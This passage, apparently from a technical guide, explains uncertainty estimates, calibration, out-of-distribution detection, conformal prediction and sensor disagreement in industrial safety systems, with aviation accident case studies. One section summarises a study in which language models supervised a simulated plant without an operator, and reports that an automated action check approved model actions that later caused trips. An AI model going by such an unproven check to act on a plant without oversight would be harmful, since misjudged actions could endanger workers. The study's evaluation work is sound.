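Agreement between the members of an ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks if they all learned from the same data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested an ensemble of ten networks on artificial data for which they knew the true curve. The networks differed only in the random choices made during training. The researchers then repeatedly drew new datasets and trained networks with different random starts on each. Predictions varied more across these networks than within the ensemble, because the ensemble missed the variation that comes from the data sample.

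The ensemble's estimates also attributed its errors to the wrong cause. In one region the true curve bent sharply and the data contained almost no noise. All ten networks smoothed out the bend in a similar way, so they agreed on a wrong answer. The split therefore showed a lot of random variation and little knowledge uncertainty. An engineer who relied on it would have stopped collecting data where more data would have been most useful. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates of knowledge uncertainty as a lower bound and checking separately for errors that all the members share.

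Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favourable picture of ordinary ensembles. They trained ensembles on many reweighted versions of the same data, which let them separate the effect of the data sample from that of random choices in training. Across their classification tasks, the random choices accounted for most of the knowledge uncertainty, and an ordinary ensemble measures that part. Their theory shows that knowledge uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

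However, that theory assumes the model can represent the true process, so it does not cover mistakes that all members share, and both results can be right. A wide spread between members is good evidence that the model is unsure, but a narrow spread means much less, especially in a plant where every member learned from the same few leaks.

### Measuring calibration and coverage

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, engineers group past warnings by their stated probability and count how many in each group were true. For 200 warnings, the result might look like this:

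| Stated probability | Warnings | True warnings | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The gaps are 10, 0 and 20 percentage points. Their average, weighted by the number of warnings, is called the expected calibration error and is 9 points here. The system's probabilities are too low for its weak warnings and too high for its strong ones.

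Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. Of the 200 warnings, 84 were true, so a system that gave every warning a 42% probability of being true would have no calibration error, but it would not help the operator decide which warning to deal with first.

Engineers test a model's intervals by measuring coverage, the share of true values in the test that fall inside them. For 95% intervals, coverage should be about 95%. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident, while higher coverage means its intervals are wider than necessary. Any model can reach high coverage by widening its intervals, as Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) therefore reports both the width and the coverage of its intervals, as well as an interval score that combines the two.

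For a 95% interval, the interval score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. If the true gas concentration is 4.5%, an interval from 2% to 4% scores 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 22. An interval from 0% to 10% does better, scoring 10, because it contains the true value. An interval from 4% to 5% scores 1 because it contains the true value and is also narrow.

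Another common measure, the negative log-likelihood, depends on how much probability the model assigned to values close to the true one. Again, lower is better. For a normal distribution with stated standard deviation *s* and an actual error *e*, it is

½ × (*e* / *s*)² + ln(*s* × √(2π))

When a model's estimate is off by 1 point, it scores 1.4 if it stated a standard deviation of 1, 2.5 if it stated 5, and 11.8 if it stated 0.2. The score therefore penalizes overconfidence far more than underconfidence. It also depends on the accuracy of the estimate and on the units, so engineers can only compare models tested in the same way.

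Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 of these measures on 26 datasets and found that many gave conflicting results for the same model, so a vendor could pick whichever measure makes a product look good. One of the two measures they found most dependable groups predictions by their stated standard deviation and compares that deviation with the typical error in each group. To make the same comparison, a buyer can ask whether the model's typical error doubles when its stated uncertainty doubles.

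An average can also hide intervals that are too narrow in some conditions. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026) describes soil moisture forecasts with constant-width 90% intervals. These intervals contained 90.6% of the true values in dry conditions but only 74.4% in wet ones. A method that let the width vary made the intervals about twice as wide in wet conditions as in dry ones, and they contained 88.6% of the true values in dry conditions and 86.4% in wet ones.

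The same problem could be much harder to see in a gas plant. If leaks are present in 1% of hours, and the 95% intervals cover only 60% of the true values in those hours, overall coverage can still be 95% as long as the intervals cover just over 95% in the other hours. An engineer should therefore ask for the coverage during leaks, even though there will be few leaks to count.

The number of readings in a test can also be misleading. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) explain why in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, using a model like the one-parameter example above. If the interval for *a* misses the true value, the interval for the average concentration is wrong at every leak rate above zero, so a thousand readings that share this error provide far fewer than a thousand independent checks.

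### A forecaster for hydrogen leaks

The hydrogen forecaster by Flehmig and colleagues uses both an ensemble and a Gaussian process. It is designed to support operators who transfer compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship. If hydrogen leaks into a closed space on board, an independent system shuts down the transfer once the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit of 4%. The forecaster is meant to give operators time to reduce the flow or start ventilation before then. It runs in seconds, whereas a detailed physical simulation of the spreading gas takes hours.

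The data come from a channel 5.8 metres long with one open end. Experimenters released hydrogen near the closed end, at rates from 0.04 to 1.27 grams per second, and 29 sensors recorded the concentration to within one percentage point. Of the 32 tests, 22 were physical experiments and 10 were computer simulations. Six simulations repeated physical experiments, so only 26 tests were distinct.

In the first stage, seven neural networks estimate how fast the hydrogen is escaping. They use readings from the first 10 seconds after any sensor exceeds 0.9%, and features such as how many sensors have detected gas and how quickly the highest reading is rising. The system averages the seven estimates and uses the result as the leak rate for the rest of the event. The average error was 0.052 grams per second, but the networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which they had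 few examples.

In the second stage, a Gaussian process uses the time and the leak rate to predict the concentration at a given position in the channel, including places without a sensor. The time needed to compute an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings. Flehmig and colleagues had more than 100,000 readings, so they used an approximation in which up to 6,000 representative points stand in for the full data.

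The two versions of this second stage were both Gaussian processes, but they differed in how they modelled the scatter of readings around the forecast. The Gaussian version assumed that the logarithms of the concentrations follow a normal distribution. The Beta version used the Beta distribution, which suits concentrations because it only allows values between 0 and 1. On four tests held back until the end, the best Gaussian version had a negative log-likelihood of 12.67, compared with −1.53 for the best Beta version (lower is better). The Gaussian version's 95% intervals were narrow and often missed the true readings, particularly when the leak rate was above 0.8 grams per second.

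Part of that difference could come from the units. If Flehmig and colleagues computed the Gaussian score on the logarithms, converting it to ordinary concentrations would lower it by 1.3 to 4.7, given the range of readings in these tests. The Gaussian version would still be far worse, with a score of about 8 or more.

The assumed distribution made little difference to accuracy. With 4,000 representative points and the same training settings, the two versions had average errors of 0.0210 and 0.0209 as a fraction of the air's volume, or about 2.1 percentage points. Their negative log-likelihoods differed much more, at 13.70 and −1.23, but an engineer who compared only the average errors would have missed this difference.

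Choosing by accuracy during development would have favoured the overconfident Gaussian version. On the data used to choose between designs, the most accurate Gaussian version had an average error of 0.0116, compared with 0.0179 for the Beta version that Flehmig and colleagues chose. On the four held-back tests, the Beta version was more accurate, with an error of 0.0176 compared with 0.0211 for the Gaussian version.

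The average error of 0.0176 (about 1.8 percentage points) assumes that the forecaster is given the true leak rate. In a real leak it has to use the estimate from the seven networks, which raised the average error to 0.0249 (about 2.5 percentage points). The errors also go in a dangerous direction, because if the first stage underestimates a large leak, the second stage forecasts too little hydrogen when the leak is most severe.

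The second stage treats the average leak rate as exact. The spread between the seven networks can trigger a separate caution, but it does not widen the concentration intervals. Filling a gap in the data with a single value has the same weakness. A possible remedy is to run the second stage once for each of the seven estimates and combine the results with the variance split. The intervals would then reflect the disagreement between the networks, but not an error that all seven share. The networks were trained on the same few large leaks, so they could easily all underestimate the rate.

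### Intervals too wide to act on

Flehmig and colleagues describe the Beta version as well calibrated. The four held-back tests gave these results for 14,694 readings:

| Stated coverage | Observed coverage | Average width (percentage points of hydrogen) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 97.4% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 98.7% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 |

The forecaster's 50% prediction intervals contained 88% of the readings, so it is not well calibrated in the usual sense. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) distinguishes exact validity, where observed coverage equals stated coverage, from conservative validity, a weaker standard where observed coverage is at least as high as stated coverage. The forecaster's intervals meet the weaker standard on these tests, and Flehmig and colleagues consider this acceptable because underconfidence is safer than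 overconfidence.

The intervals may be less cautious in use than in testing. The coverage figures appear to depend on knowing the true leak rate, which operators would not. They also come from only four tests, and readings from the same leak tend to share the same error. The second stage was trained and scored only on readings above 0.9%, so the coverage figures do not show how often the forecaster would predict hydrogen in clean air. Operators cannot know in advance which places the gas will reach.

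Even if the coverage figures hold, the intervals are hard to use. The average 95% interval is 12.8 percentage points wide, more than three times the flammability limit. Intervals near the limit are probably narrower, because the test readings averaged about 10% hydrogen and a Beta distribution usually narrows closer to zero, but they could still be too wide. If the spread were slightly smaller than the forecaster's average suggests, a forecast of 3% would have a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 7.1%, so the operator would learn only that the air might be harmless or well above the limit.

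One rule would be to act whenever the upper end of the interval is above 4%. With intervals this wide, operators would have to act on any forecast much above 1%, which is within the sensors' error. Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to trigger a safety measure when they are uncertain, because the independent shutdown remains in place. This is reasonable if uncertain forecasts are occasional, but if nearly every forecast is uncertain, operators will constantly interrupt transfers.

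The operator could instead look at the probability that the concentration exceeds 4%. Excess width pulls this number towards 50%, as a noisier sensor does. The next table compares the same spread with one half as large, both using Beta distributions:

| Forecast | Chance of exceeding 4%, wide interval | Chance of exceeding 4%, interval half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24% | 12% |
| 5% | 64% | 82% |

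Suppose the narrower intervals are correct and, as in the compressor example, stopping the transfer is worthwhile above a 20% chance. At a forecast of 3%, the wide interval leads to a needless stop. At 5%, the operator should stop the transfer with either interval, but a plant that reserved its most urgent warning for chances above 80% would fail to give that warning if it used the wide interval.

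Engineers could correct part of the problem by relabelling the intervals. The interval that the forecaster labels 50% contained 88% of the readings, so it could be labelled nearly 90%. It is 4.4 points wide on average, compared with 10.8 for the interval now labelled 90%. To choose the new labels safely, engineers would need to run the whole system, including its estimate of the leak rate, on many more leaks than the four in this test.

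## Conditions the model has not seen

Every test of a model's intervals assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. Extrapolation, which means prediction for conditions outside the training data, breaks that assumption, and it can happen during ordinary operation. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) deals with soft sensors, which estimate quantities the plant cannot measure continuously. Engineers validate a soft sensor before installing it, but a new feedstock, maintenance work or a change in control policy can make its estimates drift from the real process. Correcting the sensor with new samples, laboratory tests and retraining may take hours or days, and the biased estimates can affect alarms in the meantime.

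Modifying a plant, or just running it differently, can have the same effect. The simulated Tennessee Eastman plant has several operating modes, and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a fault detector trained in one mode may not work in another. There may also be hardly any data on rare accidents. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) describes how engineers use a virtual plant to make up for the lack of accident experience with new reactors, but a model trained this way inherits the simulation's errors. A leak can also be larger than any in the data. The hydrogen forecaster was tested only up to 1.27 grams per second, and a real rupture could release more.

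### Why a model can be confidently wrong

Suppose the pressure in a closed tank doubles with every 20 °C rise in temperature, from 1 bar at 20 °C to 4 bar at 60 °C, and engineers train ten neural networks on data from this range. Many common networks build their output from straight-line pieces, so beyond the training range their predictions continue in a roughly straight line. With slopes between 0.12 and 0.14 bar per degree, the ten networks predict 8.8 to 9.6 bar at 100 °C, but the true pressure is 16 bar. If the tank can withstand at most 12 bar, all ten networks wrongly indicate that it is safe, and their close agreement makes the forecast look reliable.

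*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports this effect for a curve that falls with the square of the distance. At distances outside the training range, an ordinary ensemble had an average error of 2.42, while the disagreement between its members was only about 9% of that. A second ensemble had the correct symmetry built in, so its predictions did not depend on angle. It remained accurate at new angles. At new distances its error was 4.88, about twice that of the ordinary ensemble, which shows that correct physics in one part of a model does not make the other parts safe to extrapolate.

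Ensembles have this weakness because, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains, their members' disagreement is calculated without explicitly comparing the new input with the training inputs. A Gaussian process makes this comparison through its kernel, which is why its standard deviation grew with distance from the gas detector in the earlier example.

Shared mistakes in familiar conditions, like the smoothed-out bend described earlier, also occur in engineering models. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) describes ten networks trained on 85 simulated crashes to predict how far a car's bumper beam is pushed in. On five further crashes, intervals that should have contained about 95% of the true values contained 42%. The lowest figure for a single crash was 5%, because nine of the ten networks made almost the same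 error. The steel thicknesses in that crash were within the range Chavare gives for the training data.

Monte Carlo dropout produced wider intervals that contained every true value in the same five crashes. Five crashes are too few to recommend the method in general, and Jiménez and colleagues warn that dropout, too, can bias a model's predictions in ways its uncertainty estimate does not capture.

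### Distance from the training data

Since agreement is poor evidence in unfamiliar conditions, engineers add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest kind measures how far the current readings are from the training data. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account that some readings normally move together. For two readings that are *z*₁ and *z*₂ standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

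*D* = √[(*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)]

Suppose a pump's flow and motor current have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, *D* is 2.1. If the flow is two above and the current two below, *D* is 8.9, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The software flags any distance above a threshold.

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, used this distance to decide when to trust a neural network that forecasts 72 hours of a reactor accident in place of a slower physics simulation. For each forecast, the software averages the distance between the predicted states and the training data. It accepts the forecast if the average is below a threshold and otherwise sends the case to the physics simulation.

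Of 550 forecasts tested, 18 failed, meaning that they were worse than using each variable's average. The detector flagged all 18, but it also flagged 330 of the 532 forecasts that had not failed, a false-alarm rate of 62%. Only about 5% of its flags were correct. So many false alarms are tolerable when a flag only uses some computing time, but they would not be tolerable in a control room.

Some accepted forecasts contained serious errors. Jeong and colleagues checked the predicted temperature at the reactor core's exit, for example whether its peak was within 100 °C of the true value. On average across four trained versions of the network, 8.8% of accepted forecasts failed at least one such check. The distance was barely better than guessing at identifying these forecasts (AUC 0.579). Jeong and colleagues note that a wrong forecast can stay close to the training data. All the test cases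 involved the same type of accident at the same type of reactor, so the results do not show how the detector would perform in a different accident.

A distance can be misleading for other reasons. If a plant has only run at 50% or 100% load, the average is 75%, so the Mahalanobis distance is smallest at a load the plant has never used. Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples avoids this. No distance can reveal a contaminant in the feedstock that no instrument measures. If an input is itself an estimate, an error in it can hide unusual conditions. For example, the hydrogen forecaster underestimates large leaks, so its estimate for a record leak could be well within the training range. A detector that used this estimate would find nothing unusual, so the detector should use the raw sensor readings.

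### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then expands them again. Engineers train it on normal data, so it should reproduce normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and reproduced readings, and the software flags readings with a large error. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, does the same with linear formulas.

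Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that PCA can perfectly reconstruct readings that are arbitrarily far from the training data. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe always agree in the training data, with readings between 10 and 20 tonnes an hour. PCA can then compress each pair of readings to a single number, the common flow. If the meters read 15 and 17, PCA reconstructs both as 16, an error of 1 for each meter. If both read 100, the error is zero, although the flow is five times the highest in the training data.

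Bouman and Heskes show that a simple nonlinear autoencoder can fail in the same way, and they found similar failures in experiments with more complex data. With PCA, engineers can catch the problem by also monitoring the compressed number, since a common flow of 100 is far from normal. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* notes that process engineers have combined the two checks for decades. Monitoring the compressed numbers is less dependable with autoencoders, because an unusual set of readings can compress to the same numbers as a normal one.

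### Detection rates on real plants

The same study compared 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. It added artificial disturbances, designed to resemble cyberattacks, to recordings of normal operation. The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each group flagged at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day. The classical group includes PCA and a version of the Mahalanobis distance, and the neural group includes an autoencoder.

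| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Oscillating flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No group detected the replay, because it used old readings from normal operation, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot identify familiar readings as false. Which other faults a detector misses depends on what it measures. A detector of sudden changes did no better than chance on a constant offset. It also ranked sensors stuck at extreme values as less suspicious than healthy ones, because stuck readings do not change. PCA separated those stuck sensors from normal data perfectly. A plant therefore benefits from using detectors that measure different things.

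The neural detectors' results on the simulator poorly predicted their results on the real plant. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, found the same with ordinary process faults. They tested 30 methods on data from two pilot-plant processes, and average scores were far below those usually reported for the simulator. No method was consistently best.

Even the 100% figures may be optimistic. The sodium study tested its detectors on data from a period also used to train them, so its false-alarm rate applies to conditions the detectors had already seen. After a change of feedstock, harmless readings could exceed the threshold all day.

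### Comparison with a physical model

A physical model uses equations to calculate what the readings should be. A simple example is the input guard's physical balance test, which flags any difference too large for instrument error to explain. Suppose 100 kg of gas an hour enters a section of pipe, 94 kg leaves, and each meter has a standard error of 1 kg. The 6 kg gap is more than four times its standard error of 1.4 kg. This check also works for a leak larger than any on record, because conservation of mass does not depend on training data.

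A model based on physical equations depends on those equations being complete. While a pipe fills during start-up, more gas enters than leaves, and a model that ignores this will report a leak. A model that tracks only flows will not detect a contaminant that leaves them unchanged. Prediction is even harder, because the model also needs an assumption about whatever is disturbing the plant.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) shows what can happen when that assumption is wrong. In the study, language models with extended reasoning supervised the Tennessee Eastman simulation without a human operator. At regular intervals and whenever an alarm sounded, the language model received a summary of the plant's state and returned a diagnosis and one action from a fixed list, such as changing a setpoint, switching on a protective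 control, or doing nothing. A separate program checked the action against fixed limits. For setpoint changes and newly activated controls, it also simulated the next six hours and rejected the action if it was likely to cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid.

The simulator used a nominal model, which describes the plant as designed, without data on the actual disturbance. It assumed the disturbance would stay at its last inferred level. Suppose the reactor trips at 3,000 kPa and is now at 2,800 kPa, and the simulator infers that a disturbance is adding 10 kPa an hour. It predicts 2,860 kPa after six hours and approves the action. If the disturbance is actually adding 40 kPa an hour, the reactor trips after five hours.

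Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise. Under basic automatic control, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet-5 with high reasoning effort and DeepSeek-V4-Flash avoided a trip in all 39, Sonnet-5 with low effort in 38, and GLM-5.2 in 37. The plant's engineered advanced control and a fixed table of rules also avoided every trip. The table identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs. Sonnet-5 with high effort identified it in all 15, but Alhazmi counted a run as correct if any of several diagnoses was right.

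In one of the three trips, the language model, GLM-5.2, mistook an imbalance in the raw materials for a sticking valve. In another, it intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and in the third, it abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. The checking program had approved the actions that led to these trips. Alhazmi reports that in the failures that developed more slowly, the simulator had predicted that an action would be safe, but the action later contributed to the trip.

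The study provides little evidence that the simulation check adds safety. The check never rejected an action in the main set of runs with Sonnet-5, and when Alhazmi removed all the checks, the plant still avoided a trip in all 39 runs. One improvement would be to report, with each prediction that an action is safe, how well the nominal model has matched the plant over the past few hours. The language model's summary already included such a comparison, but the rules for rejecting an action did not use it.

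### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to form intervals around its forecasts, and it works with any model. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) describes the usual version. Engineers set aside *n* cases that they did not use for training and calculate the size of the model's error on each. They choose *α*, the share of true values they accept falling outside the interval. They then sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. The interval is the forecast plus or minus that error.

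Suppose the gas plant has 19 such cases and accepts intervals that miss the true value 10% of the time. The position is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, so the plant uses the 18th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 percentage points, a forecast of 3% gets an interval from 1.8% to 4.2%.

The method guarantees that such intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time, without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. If the new case is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list. In 18 of those places, or 90%, it is no larger than the error that sets the interval. The formal condition, exchangeability, is that every order of the cases is equally likely. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares this condition to a stable process that is under control.

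The guarantee is an average over all the sets of cases that engineers might have collected, but a plant has only one set. For a miss rate of 1%, 99 cases are enough for the average guarantee. The 299 samples in Deng's calculation give 95% confidence in a stronger claim, that the plant's own threshold has a miss rate of at most 1%. With 99 cases, that confidence drops to 63%.

A leak larger than any of the 19 cases is not exchangeable with them. If the model underestimates the gas concentration in such a leak by three percentage points, an interval of plus or minus 1.2 points will miss the true value every time. Fang proves that no method can rule out such misses when the change is unknown. The software has to set its interval before the outcome is known, so a sudden change can move the gas concentration outside any interval narrower than 0% to 100%.

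Several variants relax the condition. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two. The first gives more weight to past errors from cases that resemble the new conditions. It could help after a change of feedstock if the relation between readings and outcome is still the same, but it cannot help if the plant has never run on similar material. The second gives more weight to recent errors, which suits gradual drift.

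Adaptive conformal inference adjusts *α* after every forecast:

new *α* = old *α* + *γ* × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it did not, and *γ* sets how fast *α* adjusts. With a target of 10% and a *γ* of 0.02, one miss lowers *α* from 10% to 8.2%, which widens the next interval. Each success raises *α* by 0.2 points. At these settings, the number of misses can exceed 10% of all forecasts by at most six, whatever happens to the plant. However, the misses can all come at the start of a leak. With one forecast a minute, six misses last six minutes, twice the time the power grid operator had for cross-checks. The software also needs the true value after each forecast, which is impossible to get for a place without a sensor and slow to arrive if it comes from a laboratory.

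Fang's own method controls the average probability of a miss more strictly. It abstains, giving no bounded interval, whenever one more miss could break the guarantee. With a target of 10%, it must abstain for at least the first nine forecasts. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (Sun and Yu, 2025) addresses sudden changes by adding a model that predicts which state the process is in. This improved the intervals on six datasets, but it presumably helps less when a state occurs for the first time.

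### Why "outside known conditions" needs its own message

A model still produces a probability in conditions unlike its training data. The ten networks in the tank example would put the chance of exceeding 12 bar at almost zero, even though the true pressure is 16 bar. An operator who acts on probabilities above 20%, as in the compressor example, would do nothing. The low probability suggests that the tank is safe, even though the model has no relevant evidence for these conditions.

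Automatically giving every unfamiliar reading a high probability of danger would also be a mistake, because the software would produce a run of false alarms whenever the plant changed. A new feedstock may be harmless, and about 95% of the forecasts that Jeong and colleagues' detector flagged had not failed.

The display should report unfamiliar conditions separately from forecast danger, for example: "Outside known conditions. Tank temperature is 100 °C; the highest in the training data is 60 °C. The pressure forecast is unreliable." The operator can then check whether the thermometer is faulty and read the pressure gauge directly. If the model also forecasts danger, that warning should stay on the screen next to this message, because it may be right.

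The message also matters when software handles the problem by itself. The soft-sensor system described at the start of this section reduces its corrections, or returns to the original model, when conditions are too far from known operation. But the new feedstock may have made the original model wrong, and without a message the operator would see a number that looks normal.

When no detector has fired, the display should not show a green light for "known conditions". About one in eleven of the reactor forecasts that passed the distance check still had a serious temperature error.

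## When sensors or models disagree

Many of the checks described so far compare one source of information with another, such as a level gauge with the flow into its tank. If the two do not match, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, and the mismatch can help the operator find out which. Where to look depends on what is in conflict:

| Sources in conflict | Example | Possible explanations |
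|---|---|---|
| Two sensors for one quantity | Two thermometers in the same pipe read 40 °C and 60 °C | A faulty thermometer |
| Sensors for different quantities | A detector registers gas, but as much gas leaves the pipe as enters it | A leak too small for the flow meters, gas from a neighbouring unit, or a faulty detector |
| Two models | A neural network forecasts a safe tank pressure, and a physical model an unsafe one | Conditions outside the training data, or equations that omit something |
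| A model and a person | The leak probability is 2%, but an operator sees frost on a flange | A leak that has not reached a detector, or a harmless cause of frost |

Two models that work differently are less likely to make the same mistake than the members of an ensemble. In the earlier tank example, a physical model that correctly predicted 16 bar would have exposed the ten networks' shared error.

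### How averaging hides a conflict

Combining several measurements into one estimate is known as sensor fusion. The standard formula gives more weight to more precise sensors. For readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, it is

estimate = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

and the estimate's own standard deviation is 1 / √(1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²).

If each thermometer in the pipe has a standard deviation of 2 °C, readings of 40 °C and 60 °C combine to 50 °C with a standard deviation of 1.4 °C. Readings of 49 °C and 51 °C give the same result, because the formula for the standard deviation does not include the readings. When the readings are 40 °C and 60 °C, the operator therefore sees a precise temperature with a 95% interval from 47 °C to 53 °C, which includes neither reading.

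A simple test catches this. It divides the difference between the readings by the standard deviation of that difference:

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Here *z* is 20 / 2.8, or about 7. If both thermometers work and their errors are normal and independent, *z* exceeds 3 in about 0.27% of checks. With one check a minute, a threshold of 3 would produce about four false alerts a day, and a threshold of 4 about one every 11 days.

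Some software widens the interval when the readings conflict. Multiplying the standard deviation by *z* gives 50 °C ± 10 °C, which includes both readings. But the central estimate is still 50 °C, and if one thermometer is faulty, the true temperature is probably near 40 °C or 60 °C.

The test also misses some errors. A 5 °C offset in one thermometer usually leaves the result below a threshold of 3, yet it shifts the combined estimate by 2.5 °C, nearly twice the stated standard deviation. If both thermometers read 10 °C too low for the same reason, the errors cancel when the readings are subtracted, and the test doesn't detect them.

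Evidence about different quantities can cancel out in a similar way. Suppose a certain gas reading occurs in 50% of hours with a leak and 5% of hours without one, so it multiplies the odds of a leak by ten. A normal flow balance occurs in 8% of hours with a leak and 80% without, so it divides the odds by ten. Together, the two readings leave the probability of a leak at the base rate.

However, if the instruments err independently, this pair of readings occurs in only 4% of hours with a leak and 4% of hours without one. Software can flag combinations that are improbable in every state it models, which gives the operator a reason to look for another cause, such as gas drifting over from the next unit.

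### Two out of three

When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which is wrong, so safety systems often use three and follow the majority. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that this arrangement, called two-out-of-three voting, tolerates both "safe" failures, which would cause a needless shutdown, and "dangerous" failures, which would prevent a necessary one. If one sensor fails in either way, the other two outvote it.

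Suppose each of three gas detectors has a 1% chance of being unable to respond when a leak occurs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are out of action is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Suppose that one in ten of these failures has a cause that disables all three detectors together. That cause alone contributes 0.1%, and the total rises to about 0.12%, four times what it was. Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) provides beta factors for the petroleum industry, based on operating experience.

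A two-out-of-three system fails if a shared cause disables just two of its sensors, as Lundteigen (2007) points out. If two thermometers have the same calibration error and read 40 °C and 41 °C while the third correctly reads 60 °C, the system rejects the only correct reading. A message that thermometer 3 is faulty would then send a technician to the thermometer that works.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause might be dirt, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes several sensors to it, such as a common location, design or cleaning schedule. A plant that cannot keep out the dirt can still weaken the coupling, for example by installing detectors that work on different principles.

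### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft lost all three of its sources of airspeed information to the same cause.

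The computers detected the problem almost immediately. Some found differences between the measured speeds, and others, using a check designed to detect blocked probes, found that several speeds had dropped suddenly. As a result, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The cockpit displays showed both changes, but no message indicated to the pilots that the computers had rejected the speed measurements.

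The pilots had learned to read the central message display to diagnose failures. BEA found that it showed many messages in quick succession, none of which helped them identify the airspeed problem. Reading them took attention away from flying. Meanwhile, the speed on the left display was wrong for 29 seconds and the speed on the standby instrument for 54, so for at least 25 seconds the left display was right while the standby instrument was wrong.

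A clear message might not have saved the aircraft. The two copilots noticed and called out the loss of speed indications, but neither started the procedure for it. They had not been trained in that procedure at high altitude, and the aircraft left its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. BEA lists the lack of a clear display of the inconsistent speeds as one of several contributing factors. It recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning when such monitoring is triggered.

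The stall warning had a related design problem. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack measurements as invalid, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, could make the measurements valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying apparently responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A warning system can therefore be silent because its data are invalid, and operators need to be able to distinguish this from silence because conditions are safe.

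After the accident, the European regulator banned one model of probe from this type of aircraft and allowed another model in at most one of the three positions. Probes of different makes are less likely to fail together, although all three still fly through the same ice.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) summarizes the official investigation, which attributed the crash to design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance lapses. One of the flaws involved MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

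The investigators' list of contributing factors, published by World of Aviation, includes this reliance on a single sensor and the absence of the AOA DISAGREE alert. Boeing had not correctly enabled the alert, which should have appeared when the two sensors differed. The sensor was already giving wrong readings on the aircraft's previous flight, and the investigators found that the missing alert contributed to an engineer's failure to fix the problem afterwards.

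The investigators recommended a working disagreement alert and changes to MCAS, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing announced that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed and that pilots could always override it with the control column.

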